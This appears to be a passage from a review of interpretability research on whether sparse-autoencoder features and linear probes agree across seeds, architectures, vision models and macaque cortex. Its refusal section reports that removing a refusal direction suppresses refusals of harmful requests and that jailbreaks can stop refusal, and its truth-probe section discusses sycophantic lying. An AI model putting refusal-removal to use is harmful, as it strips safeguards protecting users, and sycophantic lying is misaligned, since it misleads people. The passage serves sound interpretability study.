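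### Features that agree up to a rotation

The Pythia family includes several copies of the 70-million-parameter model trained from different seeds, so researchers can change the learner while keeping almost everything else fixed. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained SAEs on nine of these copies and on copies of a toy transformer that checks whether brackets match.

When McCann compared decoder vectors directly, nearly every feature at the intermediate layers of the Pythia models seemed to have a counterpart, with an average best-match similarity between 0.91 and 0.93. But one network's SAE reconstructed another network's activations poorly. The average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, where a negative value means the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the mean. When McCann fitted a single rotation between the two networks' activations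 and applied the same SAE to the rotated activations, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

McCann concludes that the networks learn the same features in bases that differ by a random rotation, and that the decoder vectors agree while the encoder fails because it takes its input in a rotated basis. The failed transfer and the recovery fit this explanation, but the decoder match doesn't, because a rotation would move the decoder directions too. If a random rotation separates two networks with 512 dimensions, the best match for a feature among 4,096 unrelated directions should have a similarity of only about 0.18.

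The match may come from the SAEs having started from the same weights. McCann trained them on about 65,000 tokens, compared with the billions that Paulo and Belrose used, so the decoders may not have moved far from where they began. Brzozowski and Chung have shown that identical starting weights can account for much of the agreement between dictionaries. Retraining McCann's SAEs from different starting weights would test this explanation. If the match disappeared, the rest of the account would be more coherent, since the transfer results don't depend on the match.

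The rotation account is also compatible with the results of Lan and colleagues, who paired features by their activations and used scores that a rotation between the networks wouldn't change. McCann, however, describes the earlier literature, including their paper, as relying almost entirely on decoder cosine similarity.

High explained variance after a rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In a control on the toy network, McCann gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance, compared with 98% to 99% for rotated activations from another copy of the network. An SAE can therefore score high on inputs that contain no features, as long as they vary along the same directions and by the same amounts as the real activations.

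A better test is whether a feature fires on the same tokens in both networks. On the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two networks was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation above 0.5. In Lim and colleagues' comparison of dictionaries for a single network, the median for stable features was 0.90, excluding features with no match. So a rotation accounts for a substantial part of the difference between the networks, but much of the detail in individual features remains unexplained.

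McCann's strongest claim is that the rotations are uniformly random, meaning that every rotation is equally likely. The evidence is that their distance from the identity matrix, measured entry by entry, averages 31.99, compared with 32.00 for uniformly random rotations, and that their eigenvalues have the distribution expected of random rotations. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of the work, McCann asks readers to scrutinize this claim the most.

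A rotation's distance from the identity and the spacing of its eigenvalues can't establish that it is random. For example, the matrix that moves each of the 512 coordinates one place along and the last to the front is not random, but it would pass both tests because its distance from the identity is exactly 32 and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced. McCann rules out this kind of matrix, since the rotations between networks are not close to any reordering of coordinates, but other structured rotations could also pass. Also, if activations vary very little along many directions, the fit barely constrains the rotation there, so that part of it will look random whatever the networks have in common. The secure finding is that the networks' coordinates are very different, which matters more for universality than whether every rotation is equally likely.

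McCann also asks for scrutiny of a comparison within one training run. At layer 3 of one Pythia model, an SAE from the end of training reconstructed activations from an early stage poorly until McCann fitted a rotation, which raised explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73. This result covers only one pair of stages at one layer. No one has tested the account on models above 10 billion parameters. McCann says it would be false if a fitted rotation failed to improve transfer between two such models, but this test is easy to pass because almost any fitted map would beat using the wrong coordinates. A stricter test would check whether firing patterns agree after the rotation as closely as they do between two dictionaries for one network.

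### One dictionary for several networks

A shared dictionary avoids the matching step. The encoder produces a single code z for each input, and each network has its own decoder:

ĥ_A = W_A z

ĥ_B = W_B z

Column i of W_A is the direction of feature i in the first network, and column i of W_B is its direction in the second. If a column is close to zero in one decoder but not in the other, only one network has the feature. Lan and colleagues mention two versions of this method, crosscoders (Lindsey and colleagues, 2024) and universal SAEs (Thasarathan and colleagues, 2025). The networks don't need the same width or coordinates, so the method suits comparisons where a rotation would be impossible.

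The drawback is that the training objective favours shared features. Suppose one network has a direction for legal text, the other has a direction for long formal sentences, and the two usually occur together. If the number of active units is limited, a dictionary can represent both directions with one feature. This causes some errors on formal text that isn't legal, but it frees a unit for use elsewhere. A researcher would then find a shared feature where the networks have two different concepts. The same pressure leads an SAE trained on one network to combine cat and car.

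The number of shared features therefore depends partly on dictionary size and sparsity. To check a particular feature, a researcher could train a separate dictionary for each network and see whether the two directions also appear in them, or test the feature on inputs that separate the two candidate concepts, such as a legal text written in short sentences.

### Transformers and state space models

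Most of these comparisons use transformers, in which each token can draw directly on every earlier token. Mamba is a state space model, which instead compresses the preceding text into a running state of fixed size. If both designs learn the same features, those features do not depend on the transformer's direct access to earlier tokens.

*Towards Universality* (2024) compared Mamba with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size, by matching each feature with its most correlated counterpart, and found broad agreement. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues report a far stronger result for Mamba and Pythia-70m in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They recorded which features fired on each of 10 million Wikipedia tokens and calculated the Jaccard similarity of each cross-model pair, dividing the number of tokens on which both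 features fire by the number on which at least one does. They classify 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features, or 99.98%, as aligned with a Pythia feature.

The number of features that Nagaraj and colleagues count as aligned depends on their cutoff. Every best match had a similarity between 0.23 and 0.41, and they set the cutoff at 0.35 after seeing this range. When two features fire equally often, a similarity of 0.35 means that only about half of the tokens that activate one also activate the other. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their categories only describe the observed data, and that random pairs of features would provide a proper baseline.

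Such a baseline matters because features without a shared meaning could produce the same scores. If one Pythia feature fired on every token, its Jaccard similarity with any Mamba feature would equal the Mamba feature's firing rate. A Mamba dictionary whose features each fired on 35% to 41% of tokens would then appear almost completely aligned. Scores for genuine matches between sparse features should also vary more than this, with some near 1 and others near 0. The firing rates would show whether frequently firing features produced the scores. Without them, the 99.98% figure adds little to the evidence from correlations in *Towards Universality*.

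The Pythia dictionary was also larger, with 32,768 features to Mamba's 12,288, so each Mamba feature had more possible matches. One of the three features that did not align fires on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that it helps Mamba keep track of its position in a document, though this is a guess based on a handful of examples.

### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

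In the largest comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. Instead of training sparse autoencoders, they calculated how similar the photographs were to one another at each model's next-to-last layer, then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 nonnegative dimensions. Each dimension is a list of weights, one per photograph, with high weights on all the pictures of food, for example. All the models saw the same photographs, so their dimensions can be compared directly even if their internal coordinates differ.

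The team matched dimensions one to one between every pair of models. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity with its counterparts, corrected for chance agreement. Scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single model gave a median of 0.84, so even the highest score across models was only about two thirds of that level. Untrained networks scored close to zero.

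People then looked at the 64 highest-weighted photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what the photographs had in common. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs at least partly by meaning, such as animals or household objects. Dimensions that grouped photographs only by appearance, such as colour or texture, were about equally common at every level of universality.

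Natural abstraction predicts this pattern, and the result goes further than the tests on language models, where stable features were not clearly more meaningful once frequency was taken into account. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 result, the stable features mattered most for reconstruction, but in the vision models, universal dimensions explained no more of a model's similarity table than model-specific ones did. So each model also contains a good deal of structure that other models lack and that people can't name.

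Mahner and colleagues also compared the models with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual processing area, as the animals viewed the same kinds of object photographs. Models with higher average universality predicted these responses better, with a correlation of 0.74 across models. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the responses better than the other half.

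Human judgements gave a similar result. People had looked at three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out, and universality correlated at 0.76 with how well a model predicted their choices. The more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of the choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference is reliable but small. Both relationships held after the team controlled for how strongly a model's dimensions followed object categories. Further training towards human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine models.

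To test what produces universal dimensions, the team varied one design choice at a time. Architecture had no significant effect among 64 classifiers trained on the same images, and neither did a larger training set. Model size and accuracy didn't matter either. The team concludes that no single design choice explains universality.

The evidence on training objectives is less clear. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, there were large differences between groups of tasks. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on simple image-processing tasks had the fewest. In two other comparisons, with nine and ten models, the estimated effects were also large but not significant after correction. With so few models, the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that the objective is unimportant.

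### Shared data as an alternative explanation

Networks can learn the same feature because they were trained on similar data, even if the feature reflects nothing in the world outside that data. For example, two networks trained on a lot of Wikipedia might well share a feature for the "External links" heading because it is common there, but that feature would describe only a website's layout. Similarly, a dictionary feature for a common fragment of web code could be universal among language models trained on web text.

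Models can also learn similar features because they share design choices. For example, models with the same tokenizer split words in the same places, which can lead them to learn features for the same fragments.

The comparisons in this literature remove different parts of the problem:

| Comparison | What differs | What the learners still share |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Pythia-70m | Starting weights | Architecture, text, tokenizer |
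| Pythia and Mamba | Architecture, size | Text, tokenizer |
| Vision models trained on different image collections | Training images | Architecture, objective, web photographs with captions |
| Vision model and language model | Kind of input, architecture | Captions that people wrote about the images |
| Vision model and macaque cortex | Almost everything about how they learned | Test photographs that people selected |

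The macaque comparison removes the most shared influences, because a monkey has not seen the training set, the captions or the category labels. A dimension that predicts its brain responses therefore can't come only from a shared dataset. But the comparison is loose, because the researchers fitted a regression from 50 dimensions to each response instead of matching individual units. The photographs also show everyday objects in the centre of the frame, so agreement about object categories is unsurprising. Mahner and colleagues point out that their models are biased towards tasks people find useful, and that their method can't recover features in superposition or features at several levels of detail. The macaque comparison therefore can't replace a comparison of dictionary features.

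Comparing models trained on different data can show whether the concepts they share depend on the training set. Mahner and colleagues compared seven vision models with the same architecture and objective but different training images. These models' universality scores varied less than those of seven models chosen at random, but all seven had been trained on large collections of captioned web images. Among four other models that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects had 0.102 to 0.106. This is consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a network trained only on faces has nothing from which to learn what trees have in common. But it means that models share "the same environment" only if their training data include the objects in question.

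A more informative experiment for language models would be to train two networks with different tokenizers on separate sources that discuss the same subjects, such as newspapers and textbooks, and then compare their dictionaries. Features for the subjects should appear in both dictionaries, while most features for layout, tokens and stock phrases should not. Researchers would also need to train several dictionaries on each network, to separate differences between the networks from the usual variation between seeds.

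## Supervised probes across seeds, datasets and models

Dictionary training produces features without anyone choosing the concepts. With a supervised probe, the researcher chooses the concept, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network would have singled out that concept. A probe for "the first half of this text contains a percent sign" would almost certainly succeed, even though that variable failed the earlier test for a natural latent.

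*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal (a model declining a request) to distinguish the claims that different kinds of evidence support. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may not represent or compute refusal there. The layer may instead encode something that goes along with refusal, such as violent vocabulary. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions, but other mechanisms may also control refusal.

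Absorption and splitting don't affect probes as they do dictionaries, because the labels fix the concept. This is why Chanin and colleagues could use probes to detect absorption.

### Equally accurate probes with different directions

Suppose s is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and n is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 10. Three pairs of probes show how loosely direction and prediction are connected:

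| Activation | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Cosine similarity | Correlation of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s, s, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (s, s, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 5) | 0.20 | 1 |
| (s, n) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.45 |

In the first row, two entries carry the same information and each probe reads a different one. In the second row, the probes differ only in an entry that never varies. All the probes in these two rows are perfectly accurate. In the last row, the two directions are nearly the same, but the second probe picks up enough noise to be right only 69% of the time. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement between directions and between predictions separately.

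Real activations resemble the second row, since they vary mostly along a small share of their dimensions. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, weight the cosine by how much the data vary in each direction. For probes u and v and data with covariance matrix Σ, their measure is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

which is the correlation in the table's last column. They trained probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, using two Llama models and one Qwen model, and then applied each probe to other datasets. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In every setting, the weighted measure explained more than 90% of the variation in AUROC. Ordinary cosine similarity explained between 6% and 72%. The weighted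 measure requires a reference probe trained on labelled data from the new dataset, so it explains why a probe transfers but can't replace the labels.

A probe's direction can also differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose the activation is (s + 3n, n), where n now has a standard deviation of 1. The best probe is (1, −3), which cancels the noise and recovers s exactly. Changing s moves the activation along (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the best probe. Used as a probe, (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.68.

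Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the directions that best detect truthfulness and sentiment are also best for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, they compared a range of directions, from a noise-cancelling probe to the mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But at an equal side effect on unrelated text, the best truth probe shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

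A dictionary feature's decoder direction describes what the feature adds to the activation, so it is more like the mean difference than like a noise-cancelling probe. A low cosine similarity between a probe and a decoder direction is therefore weak evidence that they represent different concepts.

### Control tasks

A linear probe on a wide layer can fit meaningless labels. A typical truth-probe study has 4,096 dimensions and about 1,100 training statements, so some direction separates almost any random assignment of "true" and "false". High training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the layer represents truth. Testing on new examples catches a probe that has memorised individual statements, but it can miss one that has memorised words.

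Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to detect when a probe could be memorizing a label for each word. A control task gives each word a random label, which stays the same in training and testing. Suppose a probe for nouns is 97% accurate, and a probe of the same design predicts the random labels with 93% accuracy. The design can evidently store a label for each word, so the first result shows little about whether the activations represent nouns as a category. If the control probe does much worse, the accuracy on nouns is stronger evidence that they do.

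A similar control for truth probes would give each city a random label and test the probe on new sentences about the same cities. Hewitt and Liang also recommended small probes. Michael, Botha and Tenney (*Asking without Telling*, 2020) followed this advice by using the smallest hidden layer that reached at least 97% of the best performance. Passing a control task rules out a probe that is too powerful, but the researcher still chose the concept to probe for.

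### Truth and refusal directions within a model

Agreement between random seeds is hard to achieve with sparse autoencoders but nearly automatic for linear probes found by logistic regression or mean difference, so changing the seed tests very little for them. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, has a single best solution when it includes a penalty on large weights, so all sufficiently long runs on the same data end at nearly the same direction. The mean difference is calculated with a formula and has no seed. Changing the examples, the prompt or the layer is more informative.

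Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested how the prompt affects truth probes. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", presented either alone or after a question asking whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the two probe directions were almost perpendicular, and the team ruled out the different final punctuation as the cause. Probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another. Asking the model to judge a statement seems to change which directions encode whether it is true.

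Probe directions also differ between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of truth probes trained on different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that probes transferred only between tasks with aligned directions. A similarity of 0.4 is far above chance in a space with this many dimensions and indicates a substantial common component, although the paper calls pairs below 0.5 near-orthogonal.

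More capable models may have a more unified truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares the direction that separates true from false affirmative statements with a more general one that also handles negations, and finds that the two become more consistent as a model's general capability increases. We would expect this under the natural abstraction hypothesis if better learners settle on the same concept, but the paper compares directions within each model, not across models.

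*Minionese* (2026) summarises how research on refusal has moved from one direction to several. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that suppressed refusals of harmful requests when removed and caused refusals of harmless ones when added. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

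*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that directions throughout a cone control refusal. A cone here is the set of all positive combinations of a few basis directions. Two researchers could therefore find perpendicular refusal directions that both work. As with the unstable dictionary features, the right comparison may be between subspaces rather than individual directions. Among the Qwen2.5 models tested, larger ones supported cones with more dimensions.

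*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Still, steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Sparse autoencoders showed a shared core of features, plus category-specific features that shaped the style of the refusal. The cosines would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between directions computed from two halves of the same category, which is the highest agreement one could expect.

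Harmfulness is a better candidate for a natural latent than refusal. Two parts of a request can each reveal that it is harmful, and harmfulness would exist without chatbots. Refusal depends on what a developer trained a model to decline, so there is less reason to expect different models to share it.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether truth probes trained on one kind of statement work on another. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple facts about cities separated true from false almost perfectly, but their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detected whether the city and country belong together would behave this way, since "Paris is not in France" pairs the right names but is false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated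 statements.

In layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of statement about cities. Sums and city facts share almost no vocabulary, so this is good evidence that the probe detects something more general than either topic. That may not be truth, however, because a signal for whether the model expected the statement's ending could produce the same result.

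The probes generalized poorly to harder statements. A probe trained to check whether two listed cities were in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about how many of five listed cities were in the country. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but the first probe's direction did not capture it. Probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length, because the harder statements were also longer. They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

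Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They used statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in ethics. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these generalised well to the others. They failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

- In sycophantic lying, the model gives up its original answer to match the one a user prefers.
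- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie.

A probe trained on the expectation-inverted examples had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements. If the probe partly tracked literal truth, we would expect a score below 0.5, because its training labels reverse literal truth.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions of varying generality coexist, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of them. But a single probe can work on every dataset even if the datasets have no concept in common. Suppose truth moves the activation along direction a in one domain and along a perpendicular direction b in another. A probe along a + b is accurate in both, although the domains share no truth direction.

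A probe's success on a domain left out of training is stronger evidence for a general component than its success on the training domains. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% accuracy elsewhere, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to other tasks.

Steering with domain-specific directions slightly increased Llama-8B's preference for the correct answer on factual questions, while steering with the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, which would make it useful for monitoring but not for control.

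Further training also rearranges these directions, so two networks that learned from the same text can end up organising truth differently. Ying and colleagues applied probes for four of the truth types to sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the versions trained to act as assistants.

The truth of isolated statements may also be a poor candidate for a natural latent. Knowing whether one sentence about Paris is true gives little evidence about whether the next one is. An author's reliability fits the conditions better, because each of the author's statements gives some evidence about that reliability, which in turn helps predict the others. None of these experiments tests reliability, so their mixed results aren't evidence against it being a natural latent.

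### Moving directions between models

To apply a probe from network A to network B, researchers need a map between their activation spaces. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps on 12,800 neutral texts with no concept labels. If M is the map that predicts A's activations from B's, then

h_A ≈ M h_B + b

w · h_A ≈ (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · b

If M predicts A's activations from B's, a probe w in A becomes Mᵀw in B. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so it goes through a separate map that predicts B's activations from A's. If the map is a pure rotation, the two rules give the same vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses such a rotation and tests it by steering with concepts that were not used to fit it.

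Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and mean differences between all six ordered pairs of their three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. For example, if the target probe's AUROC were 0.97, the transferred probe's would be between about 0.88 and 0.93. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

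AUROC overstates how well the transferred probes do because the target probes are close to the maximum. When measured by how far apart the two classes are, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation and still beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

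They repeated the test with a concept about the models themselves, whether a model could answer a given question. They labeled the questions using each model's own answers, and the sets of questions the models could not answer overlapped only moderately. Transferred probes still kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC. Perhaps the probes detect how obscure a question's subject is, which depends on the text all three models learned from.

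Earlier work suggests the same, mostly within model families. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transfers probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m and steering vectors for the reply's language from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map on the vectors that models use to score output words, and finds that steering vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models mostly have similar effects in the 8B model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also uses small models to steer larger ones. Its formula adds the map's constant offset to every transferred vector, but Sadeghi and Becker point out that the offset cancels when mapping a change in activation.

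Successful probe transfer shows that two networks encode the same information in places that a general-purpose map aligns. This result isn't specific to the probed concept, because the map transfers every direction, including meaningless ones. A useful control would transfer probes for arbitrary but decodable labels, such as whether a text contains a comma. If these transfer as well as a truth probe does, the result is evidence that the two spaces are similar overall, but not evidence about truth in particular.

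High accuracy on held-out examples from the training dataset therefore shows only that a classifier can decode the label. Probe results support a shared concept only when the probe succeeded on something its labels didn't cover. Examples are the arithmetic probe applied to city facts, the transfer among the five kinds of truth, and, subject to that control, the probes moved between model families.

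### Which concepts training makes linear

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, offer a theory of when a probe trained in one context should work in another. Their objects vary in shape and colour. The average activation for red squares minus that for red circles gives a shape direction for red objects, and the same subtraction gives one for blue objects. The score α is the cosine similarity between these two directions. At α = 1, a shape probe trained on red objects points in exactly the right direction for blue ones.

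They solved this exactly for a simple network without nonlinearities. After long training,

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x measures how strongly the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, compared with how strongly they depend on shape alone. ν_y measures the same for the network's target outputs. With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, α is 0.82. If either is zero, α is 1. If their product exceeds 1, α is negative, and a probe trained on red objects gives reversed shape predictions for blue ones.

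The theory therefore predicts that a concept becomes linearly readable across contexts if it changes the inputs or the training targets in the same way whatever else is true. Targets are noisier in next-word prediction than in classification with handmade labels, so ν_y is not negligible for language models. In ReLU networks, the inputs matter more and the targets less. The theory thus implies that whether a concept is linearly readable in a language model depends mostly on how consistently it affects the text.

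In deeper layers, α moves from its value in the inputs towards its value in the targets. This fits the inverted truth probes. Whether a statement about a city is true depends on both whether the names match and whether the sentence contains "not". Layers that mainly represent the match would have a negative α for truth, and later layers could have a positive α. Yang and colleagues did not test truth, so the fit is only suggestive.

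Their own tests used small image networks with 20 seeds, and α rose with depth as predicted. In Gemma 4 E2B, they examined 18 concepts, such as the difference between English words and their Spanish translations. The theory implies that nonlinearities weaken alignment, and removing one just before the activations raised α for all 18 concepts. Probes transferred at least as well for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

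In the simple network, the final α doesn't depend on the starting weights, so networks that learn the same task from the same data should represent the same concepts linearly. But if the starting weights are small, α can stay near 1 for a very long time before it falls to its final value, so networks that stop training earlier may differ. The theory also covers only how a network stores a concept, not whether the concept is a natural latent.

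### Probes that find their own categories

An older experiment came closer to testing which concepts a network distinguishes. Michael and colleagues trained a probe only on a yes-or-no task, such as whether a phrase was a named entity, but made it assign each positive example to one of 32 unlabelled classes. Extra loss terms encouraged it to use many classes and to assign each phrase confidently. They compared the classes with human labels such as person, date and organisation, using an F1 score for groupings.

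They tested two language models, the recurrent network ELMo and the transformer BERT. The classes partly matched the human labels, with an overall F1 of 0.50 for both models. Putting every entity into one class would score 0.23, and a BERT probe trained on the human labels scored 0.87. ELMo's classes recovered people well, with an F1 of 0.81, while BERT's were best at dates, at 0.70. Neither model produced classes for events, laws or languages.

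The main patterns were consistent across five training runs. Michael and colleagues reported the run that agreed best with the others, and they tuned the extra loss terms on BERT partly by how well the classes matched human labels. Both choices probably make the results look somewhat better.

A class for people that emerges without a label for people is stronger evidence that the concept is prominent in the network than a supervised probe's success. Michael and colleagues caution that the method can miss existing structure. The two models' classes also differed, with BERT's grouping people with countries and nationalities. This difference may come from BERT's tokenizer, which splits rare names into fragments.

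The two models did converge on a small distinction that the human labels lacked. The annotators separated counting numbers from ordinals such as "third", whereas both models' classes grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger numbers apart. A supervised probe could not have found this grouping because it was not in the labels.

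## Testing whether features belong to the model or only to the data

Probes and dictionaries both work on activations, which a network computes from its input text. Patterns in the text can therefore produce patterns in the activations even without training, and a dictionary that picks these up may be describing the text rather than anything the network learned. Researchers can check for this by training a dictionary on the activations of an untrained network.

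### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the activations of each trained model and on four altered versions of it:

- Random numbers replace every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- Random numbers replace everything except the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the matrix that scores output words.
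- The model has its original starting weights, which the Pythia project published.
- The model keeps its trained weights, but each token's embedding is fresh random noise every time the token appears, so the input has no consistent meaning.

The noise version is a control that should score poorly on any sensible measure. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the feature's explanation.

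For Pythia-6.9B, the trained and randomised networks had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. One standard measure can't be used here because it tracks how much of a model's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and a random network has no predictive ability.

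The trained and random networks did differ in the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature. A feature that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on 16 different tokens has 4 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as would be expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised ones it tended to stay lower, because the features fired on only one or a few tokens. But high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. Entropy was also high for the noise control, where a feature fires on whichever tokens happened to receive a similar random vector. To count as abstract, a feature needs both a spread of tokens and an explanation that predicts where it fires. Heap and colleagues call their analysis of entropy preliminary.

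Random networks keep this much structure for a simple reason. If an input x is a sum of a few directions from a list D, so that x = Dz for a sparse code z, then a random matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

A dictionary trained on Wx can recover the same code z as one trained on x, but with different directions. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, a random network with a nonlinearity even seemed to make its inputs easier to describe sparsely. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or mostly add it.

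The size of the dictionary also makes easily explained features more likely. The autoencoders had 64 features per dimension, or about 262,000 for Pythia-6.9B, whose vocabulary is only about 50,000 tokens. That leaves room for several features per token, and a feature that fires on one token is easy to explain correctly.

### What explanation scores measure

Defenders of dictionaries could therefore reply that the result partly reflects the scoring method. The score measures whether a description predicts where a feature fires, so a feature for "the" can score as high as a feature for irony. Averaging the score over features also hides what most of the dictionary's activity consists of.

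Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, use an imaginary dictionary to show how far averaging feature scores can mislead. Nearly all of its features fire on one specific pair of adjacent words each. The rest, one per dimension of the model, do all the reconstruction and have no meaning. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for a model with 3,584 dimensions, 97% are word-pair features, so if they score 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.97. But at most one word-pair feature fires on any token, alongside thousands of meaningless ones, so weighting each feature by how often it fires brings the average below 0.001. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted score alongside the usual one.

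Heap and colleagues accept much of this reply. They claim only that high average scores don't show that dictionaries for trained networks capture more than dictionaries for random ones. In earlier controls, Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. Another team also found that sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because sparse patterns in text tend to correspond to meanings, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare on the board.

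Gerasimov and colleagues ran the most informative later control, using a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Far fewer features recurred across seeds, but explanations of features could still score highly. Even in a trained network, a good explanation is poor evidence that another run would find the feature, since many of the features that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run also had good explanations.

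A language model cannot explain everything, since the explanations for the noise control predicted almost nothing. Explanations succeed when a feature follows a simple rule in the text, and random networks have many such features.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that the problem is more fundamental than scoring. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the activations' statistics as briefly as possible, from features of the model, which make the network's computation as simple as possible to describe. A method that looks at one layer in isolation finds features of the activations, and the post gives four reasons why these may differ from features of the model.

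**Structure that the network ignores.** Suppose a network computes something from two numbers, x and y, that always fall on a complicated curve in the data, but its computation doesn't use that relationship. Anyone studying its activations will find the curve and may think it matters to the network. The same can happen with real text, which reflects far more relationships than a network of limited size can use.

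A sparse autoencoder might divide a curve in activation space at a different granularity from the one the model uses. For example, it might cover the curve with 500 features while the later layers use 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely where small differences affect their computation. The activations don't show where those places are.

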